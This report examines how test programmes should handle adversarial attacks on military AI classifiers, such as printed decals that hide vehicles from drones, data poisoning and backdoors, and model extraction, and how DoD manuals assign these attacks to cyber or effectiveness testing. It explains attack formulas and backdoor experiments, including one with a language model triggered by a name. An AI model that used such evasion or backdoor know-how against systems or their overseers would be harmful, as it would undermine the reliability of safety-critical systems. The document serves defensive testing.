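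The classifier can also be right while the operator gets the wrong answer. An intruder in the ground station might change "ambulance" to "tank" on the screen, or hide the model's confidence score. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, and an attack on the display probably belongs there. But the crew would probably blame the model, and the developers might then retrain a working classifier.

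If developers retrain the classifier on pictures from the field, the enemy can try to influence it each time. Some industrial plants have a similar problem with models that detect cyber attacks. Engineers retrain these models on recent readings because the machinery changes with age, so an attacker who inserts false readings into that data can teach the model to accept them. An army could try parking ordinary lorries under the same kind of netting as its missile launchers until the drone's operators had labelled hundreds of netted shapes as lorries.

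*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, warns that human penetration testers may miss these attacks too if they look only for familiar software flaws and never check whether slightly altered inputs mislead the model. A robot could pass such a test, and a safety board might then approve its mechanics without realising that a false sensor feed could make it move dangerously.

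### The manual's four terms

The manual's glossary defines all four attacks, but not always as researchers do.

| Term | Meaning in DoD Manual 5000.101 | Meaning in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data for training, validation or testing in order to produce undesirable outcomes | Inserting or changing data during training |
| Evasion | Deliberately manipulating or deceiving an AI system to get around its intended function or make its results inaccurate | Changing an input to a finished model so that its answer changes |
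| Extraction | Using AI techniques to retrieve specific information or features from data | Obtaining information about a model, or recovering its training data |
| Interrogation | Questioning an AI system to obtain information, insights or responses | No such class of attack; "query access" is one of six capabilities an attacker may have |

The manual's definition of evasion is so broad that it could include poisoning, since corrupt training data also makes results inaccurate. Its definition of poisoning is wider than the usual one because it includes test data. A supplier who slipped easy pictures into the test set would leave the model unchanged but make it look better than it is. The manual's safeguard against this is an independent test set that the developers never receive.

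Its definition of extraction is the most awkward. Read literally, it covers an analyst who uses AI to extract number plates from photographs but may not cover an enemy who copies the drone's classifier. Test planners can avoid the confusion by stating what the attackers should try to obtain.

Attackers often extract information from a model by querying it. Someone with a captured drone could show its classifier thousands of pictures, record the answers and train a copy on them. Some query attacks can also reveal whether a particular photograph was in the training data. From a military classifier, the enemy might learn which of its vehicles an intelligence service had photographed.

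### The search for a misleading input

Training, as described earlier, is a search for weights $\theta$ that make a model's error small. In an evasion attack the weights stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a change to the input that makes the error large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\delta$ is the set of changes to all the pixels, so $f(x+\delta;\theta)$ is the model's answer to the altered image $x+\delta$. The function $\ell$ measures how wrong that answer is. The attacker limits the size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, to $\varepsilon$, often to keep a person from noticing. This size can be measured, for example, as the largest change to any one pixel. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "ambulance", they put that answer in place of $y$ and make $\ell$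 as small as possible instead.

A very simple classifier shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, and a positive total means "tank". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change goes in the harmful direction, the total moves by

$$10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1.$$

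Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.01. Testers who add random noise to their images could therefore find that this classifier's output barely changes, yet learn almost nothing about evasion.

Real image models are far more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the error. The attacker makes that change, trims it to stay within the limit, and repeats. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers lists sensitivity to small changes among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

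No equivalent of a software patch removes the problem. One of the better defences is to train the model on altered images with the correct labels, but this usually makes it less accurate on unaltered ones. Many other defences have failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues describe one research team that got past 10 methods of detecting altered inputs and another that broke 13 published defences. Stopping known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

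### White-box and black-box attackers

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. This is enough to attack many image classifiers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know a model's structure but not its weights.

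An enemy on the ground normally can't send pictures to a drone in flight and see its outputs, so even the black-box case may assume more access than the attacker has. Without a captured drone or a stolen model file, the enemy would have to train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and hope the attack transfers to the real classifier. Such attacks often transfer, though they may be less effective than they were against the substitute. If the developers started from a public pretrained model, the enemy could download the same one, which would probably make a good substitute easier to build.

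In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed roof decals to hide vehicles from models that analyse aerial images, and compared each one in simulation with an ordinary decal of the same size. A decal designed against one model raised the share of hidden vehicles by 15.2 percentage points on that model, but by only 3.2 points on a closely related one.

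Testers usually learn more from a white-box attack because it represents the worst case. If attackers who have the model's weights still fail, that is better evidence of resistance than a failure by attackers who were guessing. But they may also have failed because they searched badly. In the first attempt by Shrestha and colleagues to attack the second of those models directly, the decal hid only 0.5% of the vehicles, hardly more than an ordinary decal. After the researchers corrected the way their program searched for a pattern, a new decal hid 5.9%. As with a conventional red team, readers need to know how good the attackers were before concluding that the model is resistant.

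### Printed patterns and real cameras

A digital attack changes the image itself. On a drone, the attacker would need access to the camera's output, the processor or the data link, and someone with that much access could perhaps replace the whole video. A physical attack changes the scene, so it needs no access to the drone, but the pattern has to survive printing, distance, lighting and changes of angle. Designers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

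$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\ell\big(f(t(x,\delta);\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the printed pattern, $t$ is a randomly chosen view of the scene with the pattern in it, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over those views. The size of the roof and the colours of the ink limit the pattern, instead of $\varepsilon$.

Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals to fit these limits. They printed and scanned a colour chart to see which colours their printer could produce, restricted each decal to a flat panel on the vehicle, and removed detail too fine for an aerial camera to record. They then tested the decals in simulated aerial images on four object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles, and on several segmentation models, which label every pixel.

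The detectors mostly withstood the attack. Decals with the attack pattern hid vehicles from them in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, while ordinary decals of the same size did so in 1.1% to 4.9%. The pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points. The effect on the segmentation models ranged from almost nothing to nearly 60 points.

The decal worked much better at close range and from nearly overhead. On one segmentation model, with the camera looking almost straight down, it hid 69% of vehicles from a height of 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres and under 4% from above 50 metres. Across all heights, it hid 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and none when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

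The researchers also printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances equivalent to flying height. The decal did not hide the vehicle in any of the 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence, so the test doesn't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%. The researchers warn against applying this limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

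Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much larger effects on real cars. They made a white-box attack on YOLOv3, an older detector, and compared a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. When they inserted the patterns into images digitally, the strips lowered the detector's confidence that an object was there by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof sheet.

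In images taken from a building about 40 metres high, the order reversed, and the roof sheet reduced the detector's confidence more than the strips did. The detector kept between 20% and 34% of its original confidence with the sheet, compared with 43% in one trial and 75% in another with the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lose their effect when slightly out of place or partly hidden, whereas the roof sheet moves with the car. Their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so those measurements may be older than the paper.

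The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Woo and Lee measured confidence, which can fall a long way before a detector misses the vehicle altogether, while Shrestha and colleagues counted vehicles that disappeared. Woo and Lee also attacked a single detector whose weights they knew. In their digital test, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision, a combined score for finding vehicles without false alarms, from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. In both experiments, covering part of the roof caused some of the drop in detection.

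An enemy may not need an optimised pattern to fool a machine-learning component. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 100 web pages that had misled a commercial phishing detector and found that the criminals had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. Testers who try only optimised patterns could miss the military equivalent, such as a tarpaulin over a missile launcher.

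### Poison that clean data strengthens

An attacker can poison training data to ruin a classifier altogether or to plant a backdoor in it. Ruining the classifier lowers its accuracy, which developers will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the classifier works normally until the trigger appears. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to influence both the training data and the later scene, for example through a dishonest picture supplier and a marking on the vehicles.

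Testers might check for poisoned data by training a separate model on each supplier's pictures. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this can miss a backdoor that becomes effective only after the poisoned data is mixed with clean data.

In one experiment, the researchers took 500 pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, put a white patch in the bottom right corner of each and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small digit-reading network on these and on 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had not carried it in training, the network misread 9.8% of them as 7.

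Next they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, with correct labels and no patch. The error rate on the patched digits rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3% of the digits as 7, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown nothing unusual. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the error rate to 6.2%, so the larger amount of data did not cause the increase.

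The explanation is fairly intuitive. In the poisoned set, every picture of a 0 to 4 has both the patch and the label 7, so the network can learn that those shapes mean 7 and largely ignore the patch. The clean pictures rule this out and leave the patch as the best predictor of the label. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple statistical model:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

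$L$ is the strength of the backdoor from 0 to 1, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the unwanted behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of about 0.03 on their own and about 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind.

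The researchers saw a similar jump in a language model with about eight billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, which a copy of the model had written while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and after training on them alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question contained the trigger, the name Michael. This is close to the formula's 0.76, but the match is not independent support for the formula because the researchers chose its constants for illustration.

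In the digit experiment, the patch almost always produced a 7 on the digits 0 to 4 even before the researchers added clean data, so an auditor who tried the patch on those digits would have caught the backdoor. But in practice, the auditor wouldn't know what the trigger looked like. The experiments used small models and data the researchers had built for the purpose, and they don't show how often a vehicle classifier would behave this way. They do give developers a good reason to look for backdoors in the model trained on the full mixture, as well as checking each supplier's data.

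### Moving cameras and combined sensors

Demonstrations on single images make evasion look easier than it would be against a drone, because an enemy can't repaint a roof for each frame of the video. Shrestha and colleagues compared patterns designed for individual images with a single printable decal that had to work on every vehicle. In a sample of 24 simulated images, the individual patterns hid the vehicle every time, while the general decal hid it in 42%.

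Video also gives the drone repeated chances to recognise the vehicle. If a pattern hid it in 70% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in ten frames in a row would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. But successive frames show nearly the same view in nearly the same light, so a pattern that works in one will often work in the next. The true chance could be much closer to 70%, so testers would have to measure it over whole flights.

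Flying higher is also only a partial defense, because a drone might descend for a closer look at a doubtful vehicle, and the decal worked best at low altitude. An enemy can also choose where to park, and so influence the directions from which a drone is likely to approach.

A second sensor can help or hurt, depending on the design. Suppose the drone has a video camera and an infrared sensor, and reports a vehicle if either one finds it. The enemy must then defeat both sensors to hide a vehicle, but needs to mislead only one to create a false target. If the drone reports a vehicle only when both sensors agree, the reverse is true. Printed ink may look different in infrared, so a decal designed for the camera could fail against the infrared sensor.

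Many newer systems feed all the sensor data into one model that learns how to combine them, so testers can't tell from the design how it does so. Vassilev and colleagues report that such models aren't necessarily harder to mislead. An attack on one type of input can succeed even when the others are still correct, and researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several types at once. Testers therefore need to attack the sensors both separately and together on the complete system.

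Distance and movement offer less protection against poisoning, because the backdoor is already in the weights of every drone that carries the model. The trigger must still be clear in the camera's image, and the white patch in the digit experiment was added digitally in a fixed position. But researchers have planted backdoors in face recognition systems that are triggered by real sunglasses and earrings. An attacker who chooses the trigger before training can pick something large and plain enough to recognise from the air.

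## Whether attacks on models count as cyber or effectiveness testing

A drone can miss a lorry because someone has painted the lorry's roof or because someone has replaced the drone's model file. Painting the roof resembles camouflage, which testers consider when they judge effectiveness, while replacing the file takes a computer intrusion, which cyber testers handle. The Pentagon's test documents contain no open debate about how to classify attacks on models, but they classify them differently. There are three positions: that these attacks are cyber threats, that misleading inputs are enemy countermeasures, and that testers should combine the two.

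### What depends on the label

The label affects who runs the test. Under DoD Instruction 5000.98, operational test agencies judge effectiveness and suitability, while "live fire" organisations test lethality and survivability, including survivability against cyber attack. An operational test agency reports to its service chief, but the programme manager identifies the live fire organisations. If an attack counts as live fire testing, the office buying the weapon may have a say in who carries it out. This matters less for adversarial tests, which must be part of integrated and operational testing.

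The Secretary can also waive live fire testing of the complete weapon if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The programme then relies on tests of components, accredited simulations and combat data. The waiver doesn't cover the initial operational test, so a programme would find it harder to leave a painted pattern out of an effectiveness trial than out of a live fire test.

The classification also affects who receives the results. DoD Manual 5000.99 requires programme managers to give cyber survivability results to the officials who grant an authorization to operate. If testers class a painted pattern as a countermeasure rather than a cyberattack, those officials may never hear about it.

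In developmental testing, how a test is classified can determine whether it is compulsory. The Department of War's manual for cyber tests is binding, but the guidebook for AI is only advisory. A programme short of money could classify an attack on its model as a test of performance and treat it as optional.

### Attacks on models as cyber threats

An appendix to DoD Manual 5000.99 supports the first position. It lists changing parts of a weapon's attack surface for planners to use in the mission-based risk assessment. The list includes commercial clouds, software factories, supply chains, and AI and machine learning. For AI and machine learning, the Department of Defense tells planners to "consider adversarial AI/data attacks (e.g., data poisoning)".

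The best argument for this position is that poisoned images, stolen models and altered files pass through suppliers, storage and update routes that cyber testers already examine. Cyber testers also assume the enemy is hiding. A tester who only measures how often a finished model is right may miss a backdoor.

Cyber tests also cover recovery. If someone has corrupted a drone's classifier, the unit needs to notice, find a clean version and load it. An accuracy trial would measure how badly the classifier performs, but not whether the unit could replace it in an hour or would have to wait months for the developers to retrain it.

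The painted pattern is a poor fit, however, because the manual defines a cyberspace attack as "actions taken in cyberspace" that degrade, disrupt, destroy or manipulate. Cyberspace includes networks, the data on them and embedded processors, so the pattern has its effect there, but the enemy acts on a roof. The pattern doesn't fit the definition of electromagnetic attack either, because a painted roof only reflects sunlight, and the definition requires the attacker to use electromagnetic or directed energy, or a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

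### Misleading inputs as enemy countermeasures

DoD Manual 5000.101, on AI-enabled systems, partly supports the second position. It lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" as an example of model performance, alongside accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "tank" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real tanks that it finds. This grouping suggests that resistance to a painted pattern is another measure of how well the classifier does its job.

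The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers similarly lists sensitivity to small input changes and complex dependence on training data as general obstacles to testing AI. These properties make evasion and poisoning possible, but they also cause problems without an enemy. The guidebook also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. If engineers proved that no change of less than 2% to any pixel could alter the classifier's answer, the proof would cover faint dust on the lens as well as a faint enemy pattern.

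DoD Manual 5000.99 has more specific rules on lethality for armed systems. Testers must evaluate how enemy countermeasures and defences reduce a weapon's effect. They must also report on the enemy's "signature management", or control of how its forces appear to sensors, for example by painting a roof. The manual lists American decoys as protection against being found or hit, so they count towards survivability, while enemy decoys count against the American weapon's lethality.

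The best argument for the second position is that a commander needs to know whether the drone can find vehicles that an enemy is trying to hide. A trial with only unpainted lorries could make the drone look much better than it is, like a radar trial without jamming. Testers have to judge effectiveness in a contested environment, which Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 defines to include enemy efforts to "deceive".

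But an optimised pattern depends more on stolen information than ordinary camouflage does. A net can hide a lorry from a camera even if the enemy has never seen its software, whereas the decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed against one model worked much less well on a closely related model. Effectiveness testers therefore need cyber testers to assess whether an enemy could steal the drone's model.

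### The precedent of electronic warfare

Electronic warfare includes jamming and deceiving radars and radios. DOT&E noted in 2014 that testers had portrayed it long before they had a cyber requirement. Manual 5000.99 provides for an electronic warfare working group, specialist teams certified by the services, and a separate list of data to collect. The results can affect the verdicts on effectiveness, survivability and lethality, so a threat can have specialist testers without having a separate verdict.

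The data requirements suggest how to report evasion. Electronic warfare testers record the system's performance before and after it uses its protective measures. They also record the strength of the jamming at which protection fails, as a jam-to-signal ratio: the power of the jamming divided by the power of the wanted signal. For a radar tracking a target that carries its own jammer, the ratio is approximately

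$$\frac{J}{S}=kR^2,$$

where $R$ is the distance between them and $k$ depends on the equipment and the target. The radar's signal has to travel out and back, so it weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the jamming travels one way and weakens with the square. If the ratio is 40 at 20 km and the radar can cope with 10, it will see the target again at 10 km.

In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decals hid vehicles best from low altitude. Testers might end a radar trial once the radar has found the target, since getting closer should only help. With a lorry carrying these decals, they would have to keep flying the drone closer, because it could recognise the lorry from far away and lose it when it descends to check.

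### One combined test

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 is the best source for the third position. It describes survivability and lethality testing as "not mutually exclusive", because a weapon often has to survive before it can do any damage. It also calls for testing coordinated kinetic and non-kinetic attacks where they apply. Suppose a pattern hides an anti-aircraft vehicle from the drone, and the vehicle then shoots the drone down. Lethality testers would record a missed target and survivability testers would record a lost aircraft, though the pattern caused both.

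Separate tests can also badly underestimate what two attacks do together. Suppose a drone reports a vehicle if either its camera or its infrared sensor finds it, and each sensor finds 90% of vehicles independently. Together they find 99%. If a painted pattern cuts the camera's rate to 30%, the drone still finds

$$1-(0.7\times0.1)=93\%.$$

Dazzling the infrared sensor with a laser might also cut its rate to 30%, and by itself would leave the drone at 93%. If the enemy does both, the rate is

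$$1-(0.7\times0.7)=51\%.$$

Two teams working separately would each report a loss of six percentage points. Adding the two losses would suggest that the drone still finds 87% of vehicles under both attacks.

Testing every combination of attacks would be expensive. Five attacks, each either present or absent, give 32 combinations, and 20 trials of each would take 640 flights. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods that Manual 5000.101 recommends, could reduce the 32 combinations to six that still cover, for each pair of attacks, both present, both absent and each without the other. Those six would help testers find failures but would be poor for measuring how much each attack contributes. If the drone misses a lorry while several attacks are under way, testers need recordings from each sensor and computer to find out why.

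It therefore makes sense to test attacks separately first and then combine the ones that matter most. Manual 5000.99 calls for a "building block" approach, from components up to complete systems, but it allows separate groups to plan for cyber, electronic, kinetic and chemical threats. For a combined test, someone would have to ask the cyber and electronic warfare planners to attack during the same flight, with a painted lorry on the ground below.

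### A close reading of DoD Manual 5000.101

Paragraph 3.4 comes closest to settling whether attacks on models count as cyber or effectiveness testing. In it, the Department of Defense says that survivability and lethality testing must "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

The paragraph requires these attacks in testing but does not assign them to a threat category, cyber or otherwise. It is about live fire testing, which covers lethality as well as survivability, and jamming and missiles as well as cyber attack. A painted pattern can satisfy the requirement as a countermeasure that reduces lethality.

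Its list is also ambiguous, because "counter-AI techniques" could be a heading for the other four terms or a fifth item. The glossary defines only the other four. A separate item could cover decoys and jamming aimed at a model, but if the term is a heading, a programme could argue that the four named attacks are enough.

Paragraph 3.3 tells operational test agencies to consider security, safety and interpretability when they judge effectiveness and suitability. Its example of security is "minimizing vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace". The manual describes security in cyber terms in this paragraph on effectiveness, but covers evasion, which may not involve intrusion, in the paragraph on live fire. An agency can use paragraph 3.3 to count a hacked model against effectiveness, but the paragraph does not explicitly require the agency to attack the model.

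Paragraph 4.1.b requires planners of both operational and live fire tests to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". The word "inadvertent" matters because a careless worker who labels missile launchers as lorries can do the same damage as a saboteur, but a red team imitating an enemy would have no reason to look for that worker's mistakes.

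The paragraph treats poisoning as part of the weapon's operating environment, though it usually happens during training. Planners are to deal with it by choosing suitable test cases. These may reveal that a classifier mistakes launchers for lorries, but they won't show how the bad labels got into the data or whether the supplier would have noticed.

Testing the model by itself "may" include its performance under adversarial attack (paragraph 3.2), but live fire testing of the whole system "must" include the listed attacks (paragraph 3.4). A programme that does not undergo live fire testing, perhaps because its AI tool only sorts personnel files, could argue that the compulsory list doesn't apply to it.

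Together, the paragraphs come closest to the third position. They place attacks on models under effectiveness, survivability and lethality, but do not require a single combined test or put one organisation in charge of it.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI assurance, has its own test framework. The developmental guidebook describes the framework as having four focus areas and includes recommended actions on how people and AI systems work together. The framework can't settle whether attacks on models count as cyber or effectiveness testing, because under Manual 5000.101 the CDAO issues guidance and helps develop common tools but doesn't decide whether a weapon is effective or survivable.

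### Five attacks, from least to most access

The table sorts five attacks on the drone by how close the attacker has to get to its computers. The documents don't assign each attack to a team, so the likely testers and verdicts are inferences from the rules above.

| Attack | Access needed | Likely testers | Authority | Threat information | Verdict affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern painted on a vehicle | The enemy's own vehicle | Operational test agency, with live fire testers if the drone is armed | Manual 5000.101 on evasion; Manual 5000.99 on countermeasures | Intelligence on enemy camouflage and decoys | Effectiveness, and lethality if armed |
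| Jammed sensor | A transmitter or laser within range | Certified electronic warfare team | Manual 5000.99 on contested spectrum | Validated assessment of enemy jammers | Survivability and effectiveness |
| Poisoned public dataset | Permission to publish a picture online | Developmental testers and cyber specialists | Manual 5000.101 on poisoning; Manual 5000.99 on AI and supply chains | Cyber and supply chain intelligence | Effectiveness, and survivability if testers trace the cause |
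| Falsified data-link message | A transmitter, the message format and perhaps a key | Cyber red team with electronic warfare specialists | Manual 5000.99 on cyber attacks through the spectrum | Cyber and electronic warfare assessments | Survivability and effectiveness |
| Replaced model file | Permission to write to the storage or update route | Certified cyber red team | Manual 5000.99 on adversarial tests | The Defense Intelligence Agency's cyber threat assessment | Survivability and effectiveness |

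Testers have the least specific threat information about the painted pattern. Manual 5000.101 doesn't name a threat assessment for any of its four attacks, and an ordinary report on enemy camouflage may not mention patterns designed against a model. The Department of Defense lets risk assessors use families of threats when they lack details of a particular one. Testers could start with a generic family of optimised patterns, but they would have to decide how much knowledge of the model to assume the enemy has.

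Sensor jamming falls most clearly under electronic warfare testing. A trained model may turn jamming noise into a confident wrong answer, whereas an old radar display might fill with noise that an operator would notice. The electronic warfare team should therefore record the model's answers and confidence as well as the jam-to-signal ratio.

Poisoned data is the attack most likely to be recorded under the wrong verdict, because pilots and observers would see only that the drone misses certain launchers and would probably record an effectiveness failure. Unless someone traces the fault to the dataset, nobody will test how quickly the developers can remove the bad pictures and retrain the model. Red teams can't corrupt a real public website, so they would have to plant pictures in a private copy.

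In the data-link attack, the classifier may work correctly while the operator receives a false "ambulance" label. The manual tells planners to look for cyber attacks "in and through" the electromagnetic spectrum, so both the cyber and electronic warfare groups could claim responsibility for this test. They need to agree on who will build the transmitter and who will write the false message.

Replacing the model file is clearly a cyber attack, but it doesn't fit the AI manual's list well. The file contains finished weights, so replacing it doesn't corrupt the training, validation or test data. The manual's broad definition of evasion might cover it, since the replacement is meant to produce inaccurate results. If it doesn't, the testers' authority comes from the ordinary cyber procedures and the general instruction to treat the model as part of the attack surface.

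### Unauthorised access as a dividing line

A simple rule would be to call an attack "cyber" if it involves unauthorised access to a computer. This gives sensible answers for three of the five cases. It excludes a painted roof and a jammer, which involve no such access, and includes the replacement of a model file by an outsider, which requires it.

The rule doesn't work well for the public dataset. Suppose the developers' dataset contains a link to a picture on a website that the enemy owns. The enemy can replace the picture without breaking into anything, so the attack isn't cyber. If the enemy has to hack someone else's website to make the same change, the attack is cyber. The classifier learns from the same false picture in both cases, and the same checks on the data might catch it.

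The falsified message is also hard to classify. If the data link accepts any message in the right format, the sender needs no password and may never control the drone's computer. Some people would call that unauthorised access and others deception by radio. Testers would be arguing over a definition instead of finding out whether the drone checks who sent the message.

Insiders are a bigger problem for the rule, because they are among the oldest concerns in cyber testing. An engineer with permission to update the drone's model could use that authorised access to load a corrupted one, which would be an unauthorised act. Manual 5000.101 handles this case better because it defines security partly as resistance to "intentional, unauthorized act(s)". That wording helps little with the painted roof, though, because an enemy army doesn't need authorisation to paint its own lorries.

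The attacker's access at the start of a test doesn't separate cyber testing from effectiveness testing either. Manual 5000.99 tells cyber testers to try three starting conditions, and in one of them the attacker has neither physical nor logical access. None of the three gives the attacker physical access without logical access, which is roughly what an enemy has after capturing a drone without its password. That enemy could copy the drone's classifier by querying it, without logging in.

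Access is still useful for choosing testers. A red team that knows how to break into an update server should attack the model file, and people who understand cameras and camouflage should design the painted roof. But the verdict should depend on the attack's effect on the mission. If the drone misses its targets, that counts against effectiveness, whether the cause was paint or a stolen password. If the unit then can't restore a working classifier, that counts against survivability as well.

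Some attacks would need both teams, one after the other. The cyber red team could try to steal the classifier from the developer's storage. If it succeeded, the operational test agency could give the classifier to its camouflage designers and fly the drone over lorries painted with patterns made for that model. If the theft failed, the designers would have to use a public substitute model, and the trial would probably show a smaller effect.

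## How the two phases have been applied to machine-learning components

To attack a drone's classifier thoroughly, testers need the classifier, its training data and access to the computers that trained it. Since December 2024, DoD Manual 5000.101 has made programmes responsible for arranging much of this. There is very little public evidence of testers using this access in a cyber test of a weapon. A research programme announced in 2025 is meant to work out how to run such a test.

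### Access to the model, its data and its developers

The Department of Defense requires the programme manager to give the operational test agency and the live fire organisations access to the model's technical specifications and the training data, including metadata such as the time and place of each picture. The team that plans the tests must include AI experts.

The contract with the developer settles the details. The test organisations advise the programme manager on terms that would give them access to:

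- the developer's computing environment and the network it uses to keep track of versions
- the training and validation data
- each model's structure and trained parameters
- the training method, including settings such as how far each step moves the weights

The trained parameters are especially useful to an attacking team because they make a white-box attack possible. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a more general reason to want them: nobody knows how a black-box AI component will perform in scenarios that testers haven't tried.

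The contract terms in Manual 5000.101 are meant to let testers check the developer's performance results. A contractor could let testers read the training logs but refuse to let a red team break into the training computers, so the contract has to permit both.

Under the Department of War's February 2026 manual, the government runs developmental tests on the software factories it owns, and contractors test their own. The contractor's testers must be independent of the developers, and the government must at least observe. If a company trains the drone's classifier on its own computers, the testers attacking those computers may work for the same company.

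The February 2026 manual also lists AI as part of the attack surface. Planners must consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and model extraction. Including parameters comes closer to covering a replaced model file than the definition of poisoning in Manual 5000.101, which mentions only data. But planners only have to "consider" these attacks, whereas for software factories they must "evaluate" the tools and processes. A planner could meet the requirement by recording that poisoning is unlikely and doing nothing further.

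Detailed guidance on AI came later than the general guidance. CSIAC's *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025) listed an online appendix on cyber developmental testing of AI-enabled systems as due in August, after the main guidebook had come out in June. The Department's February 2025 cyber guidebook for operational tests has a checklist question on whether the test plan covers AI or machine learning. Reviewers could use it to identify a plan that leaves out the model altogether, but a "yes" could cover anything from testing with a few altered images to months of attacks on the data pipeline.

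### Test data that developers never see

Manual 5000.101 divides the data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Set the model's weights | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust settings during development | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measure the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judge how the model performs in operations | Testers only |

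Testers withhold the independent test set because a developer who knows the test pictures can adjust the model to suit them, even unintentionally. The set must represent real operations, contain some conditions unlike those in the training data, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It may include synthetic pictures, and the Department of Defense expects it to grow.

The independent set must not share any example with the other three. For video, this rule still allows near-copies, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are separate examples but show almost the same scene. To keep near-copies out, testers need metadata showing which flights the training pictures came from.

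The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets. This role differs from that of the trusted agents in a red team attack. A red team should separately attack the agent's storage, because someone who copied the independent test set to the developers could make a poor classifier look good without tampering with the drone.

Even a secure independent set will probably miss a backdoor, because its pictures are unlikely to contain the trigger.

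### Data cards, model versions and retests

A programme's test strategy must include a data card and a model card. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card gives the model's intended uses, its limits and its measured performance under various conditions.

For the drone, the data card might show that one supplier took 60% of the pictures, and the model card might show that the classifier finds 92% of tanks in daylight but only 71% at dusk. From these cards, a red team would learn which supplier to imitate and what time of day to attack. The developers probably supply most of this information, so the testers also have to check it.

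The operational test plan must state when and how often developers train the models, and whether they do so during the test. It must also trace changes in the data and the models from version to version, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. In its 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests; a result without a version number may describe a model no longer in use.

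The programme manager needs criteria for when to retest a system after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment, and list the measures testers will need to repeat as the system gets new sensors or data. The Department of Defense sets no numerical threshold, so one programme might retest after accuracy falls by two percentage points while another might wait until it falls by 20. When reviewing the strategy for a system under oversight, the Director can object to a lax threshold.

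The Department of War lists changes after which developmental testers should reassess cyber risk. Retraining is not listed separately, but software releases are, and new weights would normally arrive in one. New attack techniques are also listed, so a test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

### The public record of tests

The clearest public records cover the Cyber Assessment Program's three AI and machine-learning events in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the initial assessment of Advana, the Department's data and AI platform. They don't show whether the assessors attacked a model, the computers around it or both. Assessors could take control of the platform with a stolen password and learn nothing about how its models respond to misleading data.

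An AI-enabled weapon can complete an adversarial assessment without having its model tested, because the red team may spend all its time on the networks and data links. To count the assessment as a test of the model, a reader would need to know which model the team attacked, how it did so, and how the attack affected the mission.

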